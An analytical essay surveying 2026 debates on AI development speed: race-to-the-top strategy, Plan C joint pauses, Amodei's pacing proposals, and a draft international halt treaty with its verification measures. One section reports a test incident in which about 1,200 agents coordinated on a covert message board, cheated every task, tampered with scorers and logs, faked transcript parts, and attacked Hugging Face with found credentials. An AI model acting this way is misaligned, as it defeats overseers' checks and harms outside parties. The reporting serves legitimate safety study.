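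In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on *Core Views*, Matuschak complained that the company had not discussed whether other developers would pay attention to its safety work, or why they should. The theory of a race to the top offers an answer, which is that competition for staff and customers spreads good practices. Matuschak also complained that *Core Views* did not discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to go faster. The theory is less helpful here, because the same competition also rewards speed. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom and regards the race to the top as a force against it.

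Amodei also insists that the aim of a "race to the top" is to prove that responsible practices are possible and to use market pressure to spread them, not to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. One could still object that a company needs to move fast to have any influence, and he concedes part of this. He writes that the leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks a company that is not in the lead can still have some effect, though a weaker one.

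Whether a careful developer lowers the overall risk depends on how much others copy its precautions and how much it speeds up the field, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose five developers are equally likely to build the first superintelligence, and each has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If one halves its own risk and the others change nothing, the overall risk only falls to 18%. If the other four copy it enough to cut their risk to 15%, the overall risk falls to 14%. Now suppose the careful developer also speeds up the field, and the lost time raises everyone's risk by a quarter. With the copying, the overall risk is 17.5%, still below the original 20%. Without the copying, it is 22.5%, which is worse than if the fifth developer had been as careless as the others but had not sped up the field.

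### A voice in policy

Leading companies also have more influence on lawmakers. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, even CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic who thinks the company's overall plan is deeply flawed, lists its usefulness for policy among the points in its favour. Frontier developers know things about their models that officials do not, and they can show that a rule is workable by following it before anyone makes them.

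Amodei is trying to do this. His November essay outlines possible legislation for frontier AI and describes steps Anthropic has voluntarily taken towards it. The company had already committed to embedded evaluators, and he notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. That fits the theory, but it does not show that Anthropic's example was the reason for the Accord's position.

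This argument assumes that a safety-minded company will use its influence to get safer laws than the country would otherwise have, but its business interests may push it the other way. Mowshowitz found a leaked draft bill from Anthropic stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act it was based on. He thought it "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. People can settle such disputes by reading the drafts and watching what a company lobbies for, at least when the documents become public.

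It is harder to tell whether people need to be at the front to have influence. Jacob Coxon got a lot of attention by leaving the industry in September. But the press listened to him largely because of the jobs he was leaving, so his case gives some support to both sides.

### A lead that can be spent

A company that is six months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for almost six months and still be first. People who want careful companies to lead often think of this time as something to build up and then use for safety work.

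The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, which was sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, thinks developers need to draw on their lead throughout development. To keep AI under control, they have to pay for more monitoring during training and delay whenever a situation looks risky. Only companies with some market power and a lead over at least the trailing companies can do both. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the others would catch up and companies would take bigger risks.

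Others would save the lead for one critical moment. Judging by Anthropic's behaviour, CA23 thinks the company's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use up its lead on alignment research, then let AI improve itself the rest of the way and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that changes the world's prospects. The first half resembles Bostrom's advice to reach the capability quickly and pause before deploying it. It also resembles rushing, which Amodei says is not what he means. A company must be in first place to have a lead to use, though it can take part in the race to the top from second. Anyone who relies on using a lead therefore has a stronger reason to accelerate than someone who relies only on setting an example.

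For the plan to work, the company needs a long enough lead, it has to recognise the critical moment and actually stop, and the pause has to improve safety a lot. Outsiders can estimate the length of a lead, and CA23 expects Anthropic's to be less than a month. How much a month would improve safety is much less certain. At the rates Bostrom assumed for the burst of safety progress just after the capability exists, a one-month pause would cut a 20% risk to about 18%, but nobody can measure the real rates until such a system exists. A month might help more if the company's own AI did most of the safety research, but the company would then be relying on systems whose alignment was in doubt.

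A lead may also be hard to keep. In the 2023 discussion of *Core Views*, one commenter observed that news of a company's success tends to leak, and that knowing something is possible is often most of what a competitor needs to copy it. A company could therefore lose its lead even if it kept the model itself secret.

### Plan C

A company that pauses alone falls behind once the pause outlasts its lead over the next company. If two careful companies are a week apart and six months ahead of everyone else, the leader can pause alone for only a week before the other catches up, but the two can pause together for about six months before anyone else does.

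The blogger Scott Alexander defends a plan of this kind as a fallback in *Against SURA* (2026). SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He uses it for the view that companies and countries that take alignment seriously must stop building frontier AI even if their rivals continue, and that employees who take it seriously should quit. His own preference is Plan A, a global pause. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Plan C is Alexander's label for everything other than working towards that pause. A more specific version comes from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises Plan C in four steps:

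1. "Alignment-pilled" companies, meaning those convinced that alignment is a serious problem, widen their lead over the rest as much as possible.
2. When AI is about to become superintelligent in a really dangerous way, they pause together. There may be only one such company, in which case it pauses alone.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as they can.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

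Alexander has since restated his order of preference in a reply to Vitalik, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is for the companies that take alignment most seriously to "work out a pause among themselves". He acknowledges some risk that they will fail to do so.

Alexander argues for preparing Plan C now because a global pause probably won't happen, and without one, many of the futures that go well are ones in which Plan C worked. Mowshowitz criticises much of *Against SURA* but agrees with this argument and considers it Alexander's strongest. They disagree about how much the two plans conflict. A global pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for verifying that everyone has stopped, while Plan C needs companies that take alignment seriously. Alexander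 worries that telling these companies and their staff to stop would wreck Plan C for a pause that may never happen. Mowshowitz thinks most of the work helps both plans, and that even a reasonable campaign that called only for stopping would probably help Plan C a little.

Vitalik's more basic objection is that Plan C is, in practice, the same as the openly nationalist plan to build powerful AI before the bad guys do. Both begin with a group that is confident it is the good one, but its rivals may be equally confident, with equally good reason. If every developer that considers itself the careful one follows step 1, the plan produces the race it was meant to win. How many developers think this way is partly a question of fact, but measuring their lead can't settle which of them deserves to be trusted.

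Plan C also needs the careful companies to stop at the same time. Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a promise to pause if others do is not always easier to get from a company than a promise to pause regardless. A company that makes the conditional promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies tend not to do. Under Plan C, the companies would also have to agree that the critical moment had come and on how close the nearest outsider was. A short joint pause, tried before much depended on it, would be better evidence of whether they could manage this than anything they have said so far.

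## The case for slowing down without stopping

Plan C delays the pause until just before AI becomes dangerous. In the second half of 2026, many people at the same companies began to argue for slowing down immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says that under pacing, companies would keep training more capable models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

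### What the employees asked for

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the US government's help in developing tools for a joint slowdown, rather than for the slowdown itself. Its signers wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said governments and companies might need to buy time, but warned that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow everyone down together. The statement did not list those tools, but a joint slowdown would at least need some way to measure how fast each company was moving and to catch any that cheated.

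The 1,171 signers included some of the people who decide how fast the companies go. Amodei signed, as did Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Some added comments that went further than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

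Someone could have signed a request to build a way of slowing AI development while hoping never to use it. The long list of signatories is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies worry about automated research, but weaker evidence that they wanted to slow down in July.

### Why 2026 and not 2023

Amodei thinks the pause the 2023 letter called for would have made little sense, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying their alignment, he writes, was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The delay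 would also give the public more time to decide how it wants to use the technology.

He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI progress has sped up since the summer. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. If that is right, the company could halve its speed and still match its 2025 pace. Amodei says that progress under his plan "will still seem fast". The second reason is what OpenAI's agents did in July.

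### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked on the case with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did.

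The agents all installed software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of the others there. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task used the store to set up a message board. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter account by one of the investigators, reports that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat on every task. They had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag without breaking into anything. But they had also read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated. They spent the next few days trying to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell,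 OpenAI had never implemented.

They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter the logs and tamper with the scorer. One agent directed much of this, sending out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ended their own runs so that the others could see how the scorer reacted. Another agent found login credentials for Hugging Face and designed a malicious upload that made the site's server return unrelated files. By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents had joined the attack, although their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside their task. Their most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked.

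Amodei describes the swarm as "a fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. METR's findings support his account of cooperation and sacrifice, but the agents were trying to pass a test, a much narrower aim than "fanatically devoted" suggests. Greenblatt adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that when they faked parts of their own transcripts, the fakes were small and easy to notice.

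This is only mildly reassuring. The more capable swarm that Amodei fears could do enormous damage without hating anyone, just by treating other people's computers as a means to a better score. He also reports similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, and thinks every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly "the last one we get".

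The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR admits are often unreliable, to read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the later part of a break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions but says that, while editing the report, it kept in mind that companies might stop inviting outside investigators.

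### Three steps

Amodei's first step would place outside evaluators permanently inside each frontier company, a much stronger position than METR had. They would check that the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators get the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and can publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

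Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models. But *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators also matter for the rest of his plan, because no company will keep to an agreed speed for long if it suspects the others of cheating. But evaluators can only observe and report, so if they find that a company is going too fast, somebody else has to make it slow down.

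In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this might break competition law, so Amodei thinks the companies would need the government's support.

The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Nolan reports that Amodei would start with something in every country's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. In November, Amodei restated this step as cooperation with China on AI safety while the US keeps its export controls. He also welcomed a new hotline for the US and China to report AI incidents to each other.

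### From an appeal to a law

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines a possible US law based on five principles. Eli Lifland quotes and discusses them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

1. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and tell the public about serious incidents.
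2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without any human involvement or understanding.
5. The law would pace the frontier itself. Amodei favours blocking models that cross certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

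The government could block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. This matters because an unreleased model can still help build the next one.

The speed limit is the most novel of the five. Companies have used AI in small ways to improve AI for years, such as writing code that filters training data, so a ban on all such uses would be hard to justify. Amodei wants a line between these small uses and full automation, and suggests a waiting period. Companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models during that model's first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. The wait would slow every round of self-improvement and give people more time to find a model's faults.

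Lifland supports the first three principles and likes the idea of a waiting period. He objects to the fifth because he would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. He thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that any decision to block a model will involve contested judgement calls. He would still give the government the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

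### What the 14-day wait covers

As an experiment, Anthropic will observe a short version of the waiting period itself, without waiting for the law to require it. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to the commitment quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

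Under the commitment, Anthropic's researchers can continue capabilities research during the two weeks with help from all its older models, and can use the new model for safety research. The company can also sell the new model and start training the next one. The 14 days begin when training ends, and the commitment does not mention partly trained versions. Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. Research can be hard to classify, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Embedded evaluators could check whether the company was applying its own rule honestly.

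Anthropic announced other measures on the same day. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company is postponing the training of its next model by six weeks, a delay Amodei calls "very substantial", and moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

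Lifland estimated that applying the 60- to 90-day wait to every improvement in models from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If the company kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, he estimated delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay in training would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, which lets the company start the postponed training with better methods.

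These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. But even if the true delays were twice as long, Anthropic's own measures would gain only a small fraction of the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for, and the proposed waiting period alone would gain less than a year. The rest would have to come from his fifth principle or from agreements with other companies and countries.

### Altman, Hassabis and Musk

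The heads of the other leading companies have endorsed slower development in much less detail. Musk's "Dario is right" did not commit SpaceXAI to anything, and Hassabis had reservations about the details of Amodei's plan. Altman's company, OpenAI, had said it would slow work on Astra because of one specific danger. That is different from a general rule about how fast any company may go. By December, OpenAI had become more explicit, and a section of Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) is titled "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace".

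OpenAI gave METR access for six days after something had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic has promised evaluators permanent access. Of the four men, Amodei has made the most specific commitments, so he is also the easiest to criticise.

### Whether pacing is enough

Lifland shares Amodei's goal of making the risks of AI "very small", but expects it to take many years of slower development. He doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to align a superintelligence within a year or two, even if AI speeds up their work. America's lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks researchers need, so he concludes that the US probably cannot slow down long enough without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.

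Amodei includes global coordination in his plan. Lifland acknowledges that Amodei never explicitly says the US could manage without it, but objects that Part 2 hardly mentions it. They disagree mostly about how difficult alignment is. A slowdown among American companies might fit within the country's lead if alignment takes only a year or two of extra work, but not if it takes ten. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

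The article *America First* asks whether the US could control the pace of AI development by itself, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. The answer depends on why China is behind. If Chinese companies advance mainly by learning from American models, they would slow down when the Americans did. If they can advance without those models, they would use a long American slowdown to catch up.

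Häggström is much harsher than Lifland. In September he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, when the driver needed to stop. After reading Part 2, he decided that 85 km/h would have been closer. If Anthropic is six model generations away from being unable to stop its AI, six waits of 14 days would give humanity only 84 extra days.

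He calls this calculation optimistic. It assumes that research stops during each wait, which Anthropic's commitment does not require. He also suspects that six generations is too many. He accepts that Amodei would like longer waits, but objects that Anthropic won't adopt them unless its competitors do. In his view, a company on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

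Häggström's criticism of how little time the 14 days would add is fair. Amodei does not claim otherwise, and describes the wait as a small first step. He has also said that it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lifland calls the gain "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising such a wait. A company that has tried a two-week wait will know more about how to define and enforce a three-month one. This defence will look weak if the wait is still 14 days after the next few models.

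### Whether to slow down at all

In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, said of the alarm over AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." He believes developers are responsible for making their products safe and need no one's permission to slow down. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, took this as a challenge to companies that say they want to go slower but ask the government to act first. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks wants product liability to keep AI companies in line and opposes having the government approve models.

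He is right that nobody is forcing Anthropic to go fast, and the 14-day wait is a small example of a company slowing down without permission. *Pacing the Frontier* would answer that a company that slows down alone soon loses its place to a faster one. Anthropic is willing to wait 14 days alone, but 60 to 90 only if a law binds everyone, which suggests how much it is prepared to lose.

Amodei agrees with Sacks that companies should be liable for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and says that complying with a new AI law should not protect them from liability. But he thinks regulation is also needed. Mowshowitz agrees, because liability alone does not give companies the right incentives. Courts usually award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore a weaker deterrent against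 catastrophes, which worry Amodei most, than against smaller harms.

Sacks also objects that slowing down would let America's adversaries catch up. Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the US has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. His answer is more plausible for a delay of a few months, which Lifland expects from the proposed waiting period, than for the year or two Amodei would like.

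## The case for an international halt, and whether rival states would keep to one

Lifland thinks alignment will take longer than any slowdown the US could manage alone. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic, arguing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes this claim and considers what governments should do if it is true. It includes a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

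### Why it might not matter who builds it

Developers build a modern AI model by running a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, known as weights, until the model performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from the weights what the model is aiming for, so nobody can install a particular goal or check that the right one is there. Scher and colleagues add that developers still fail at easier problems, such as stopping users from talking models into giving prohibited answers and stopping models from cheating on their tasks. Humanity might not recover from the first serious failure with a superintelligence.

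If this is right, any company or country that built a superintelligence would lose control of it, no matter how careful or democratic it was. People who accept the argument are therefore unmoved by the warning that a worse company or country might build one first.

Few people in the field would say that anyone knows how to align a superintelligence today, but it is harder to show that nobody will learn in time. Amodei expects developers to learn by working on increasingly capable models, and the events of 2026 do not settle whether he is right. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cheated much as Scher and colleagues describe, but they also left a record of their reasoning that investigators could read.

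A person can favour a halt without being nearly certain of disaster. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify one, since governments demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry.

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argues that stopping too much AI work does far less harm than stopping too little. Banning safe work delays its benefits, but allowing one project too many may leave nobody to correct the mistake. Since nobody knows where the danger starts, this is a reason for governments to ban more than seems necessary.

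Grace's argument is strongest for someone who cares about future generations, because a ten-year delay hardly matters to a civilisation that might last for many thousands of years. It is weaker on the person-affecting view that Bostrom used, because lifting the ban later would not bring back the people who died in the meantime. The argument also assumes that governments would lift a ban that proved unnecessary.

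### Two designs

The draft treaty, from November 2025, is a legal text with commentary. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In it, the US government makes wise decisions and other countries behave as they normally would. The project calls this Plan A, which Scott Alexander prefers to Plan C. It calls a complete halt Plan S, and Lifland gives the draft treaty as an example.

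| | Draft treaty | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Large training runs, research into more capable general AI, and better AI chips | At first, all new training; later, any model above a shared limit |
| Threshold | 10²⁴ operations to train a new model, 10²³ to train an existing one further | A ceiling on capability that the US and China raise together |
| Length | Unlimited, possibly decades | A pause during negotiations, then slow progress, then a second pause in the mid-2030s |
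| Checks | Tracked chips, inspectors, interviews with researchers | Tracked chips, audited data centres, published algorithms |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Destruction of chips if the deal breaks down |
| End | When alignment research has succeeded for years and misuse is under control | Superintelligence in about 2040, or later if alignment takes longer |

The treaty would set its thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Their limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations as the treaty would allow. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese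 inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

People could keep using existing models, and governments could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But governments would have to restrict research too, since better algorithms would otherwise let developers train more capable models within the same limit. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They would ban research into better ways of training general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The nearest precedent is a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it.

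The AI Futures Project wants AI to keep improving, mainly because it does not trust the deal to last. Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains the schedule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the early 2030s, the US and China start raising the limit on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they stop at models about as capable as the greatest human geniuses. They keep those models inside guarded data centres, use other AI systems to watch everything the models do, and set billions of copies to work on alignment and other problems.

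In the story, once everyone is very certain that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, while humans continue to run ordinary policy. The AI systems start work on superintelligence only after that. This happens in 2040, but Alexander thinks that people should agree if the aligned systems ask for time until 2100.

Even in the slow years of this plan, the economy would grow faster than it ever has. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

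Plan A relies on getting honest alignment research out of AI systems that people do not yet fully trust. Scher and colleagues call a similar hope at the AI companies "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". They fear that any AI system capable of solving the alignment problem would be too powerful to be safe. Plan A is still a gamble, though a less reckless one, because it allows years for the work and keeps the models confined.

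The AI Futures Project is fairly sympathetic to a full halt. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes its view that the choice depends on how stable a deal would be and whether more capable models would help with safety early on. The project is unsure, but thinks even a well-run halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race. So the two groups disagree about diplomacy as well as about AI.

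A critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Plan A has no real procedure for making decisions. The plan goes into great detail about making each country's computing visible to the other, but much less about what happens when they disagree over what they see. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the plan's answer: "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". The draft treaty is clearer about who decides. An Executive Council, initially just the US and China, would have to agree unanimously on every active decision, which would give each country a veto.

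### Checking that everyone has stopped

Both plans depend on tracking chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory and track them to their destination.

To find the chips already in use, governments would combine sales records, power consumption, satellite images and tips from insiders. Under the draft treaty, they would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold because 16 H100s would take about a week to do the amount of computation at which monitoring starts, and about two years to reach the amount that is banned.

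Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. Training a model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Operators could therefore connect the chips with slow cables, which would let people use existing models but make training new ones impractical. Inspectors could also measure heat and power, or rerun some of an operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

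Much of the monitoring a halt would need has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear sites with over 1,400 cameras, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the START I nuclear treaty. A ban on research is harder to check because people can come up with ideas without using many chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments could interview many of them and track where they work. People who reported violations could get asylum abroad.

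Small sites would be the easiest to miss. Intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A government that wanted to cheat could also obstruct the search on its own territory.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If China used the other 1.5% for a secret project, the group calculates that the project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. These estimates are reassuring if correct, but they come from a group whose own proposal, Plan A, depends on them. If 5% of the chips stayed hidden, the secret project would have over three times as much computing power. Plan A would also help the project by requiring frontier companies to publish their algorithms,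 though the companies would keep their models' weights private, partly so that a secret project could not use them.

The technology for verifying a halt is not ready either. Alexander expects suitable monitoring equipment to take one or two years. Scher and colleagues think chips that could resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years. Until then, countries would have to let foreign inspectors stay in their data centres or leave many of their chips idle.

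The draft treaty's rules for surprise inspections also have a weakness. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council had unanimously approved the inspection, so the US and China could each block inspections of their own territory. Each country's intelligence services would also be looking for violations, and a refusal would raise suspicion, but suspicion alone is a poor basis for deciding whether to end the treaty or bomb the site.

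The biggest problem, which has appeared since the draft came out, is that by Amodei's account AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues reasonably thought that existing models could do little to bring superintelligence closer, so people could safely go on running them. They warned that once models could do much of AI research, governments would need to control how people used them as well as how developers trained them. An inspector would then have to tell whether a permitted model was helping a chemist or designing a better model. Slow cables would not help the inspector do this, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard such monitoring would be.

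### Whether an authoritarian state would overtake

Amodei rejects a halt mainly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government with a large enough lead in AI might disarm its rivals, or watch its own citizens so closely that nobody could ever remove it. Amodei therefore thinks a halt that only democracies observed could itself cause a permanent disaster.

An international halt is meant to include China, so the objection that China would catch up while other countries pause applies only if it refuses to sign, or signs and cheats. How much either would matter depends partly on how far behind China is.

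Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They based this on data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares each country's best models on a set of benchmarks. More recent reports differ on whether the gap is shrinking. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, wrote in September that China appeared to be erasing the American lead, and quoted an expert who called the gap "narrow and fragile". In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. The next month, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

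These figures can both be correct, because China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, gives the gap in scores and Ahmed gives it in time. They would agree if the best American models improved by 3% over the last nine months. A small gap in scores can also mean a large difference in ability when most models get nearly all the questions right.

If American companies keep their best models private, comparisons of public models will also make China appear to be catching up even if it is falling behind. This problem has become more serious since Anthropic paused the general release of its new advanced models. Outsiders know less about private models than public ones, although the private models matter more for judging who would win a race.

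The US has tried to preserve its lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chan and Castillo point out that China has been catching up rapidly anyway. The restrictions may still have slowed it down. Ahmed lists them among the main pressures on Chinese companies, and the AI Futures Project expects America's advantage in computing power to add to its lead over time. But the restrictions also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which foreign inspectors would find harder to monitor than a few factories in Taiwan.

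Chinese companies can also keep up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six of these companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", and Ahmed describes an American crackdown on the practice.

An American halt would slow companies that rely on distillation but probably not stop them. A company that has used distillation to get close to the frontier also has skilled staff and its own chips, so it could continue on its own, though more slowly.

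### What China has said and might want

Chinese leaders have spoken in general terms about limits on AI. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he said that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. At least one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, has accepted a limit on paper. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set level. The companies set those levels themselves, so the promise falls far short of accepting inspectors.

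During Xi's visit, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. The next round of talks was due in November.

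A hotline could help if an AI system escaped and attacked computers in both countries, since each government might otherwise suspect the other. But it does not limit anyone's research. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest working up to a treaty in stages, starting with steps that build confidence and make each side's activities more visible. The hotline resembles one of those first steps, and most of the others have yet to happen.

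Xi's words are weak evidence about what China would sign, because a government that planned to cheat could say the same. China's interests are better evidence. The AI Futures Project thinks China might agree because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. China also has the same reasons as everyone else to fear losing control of AI.

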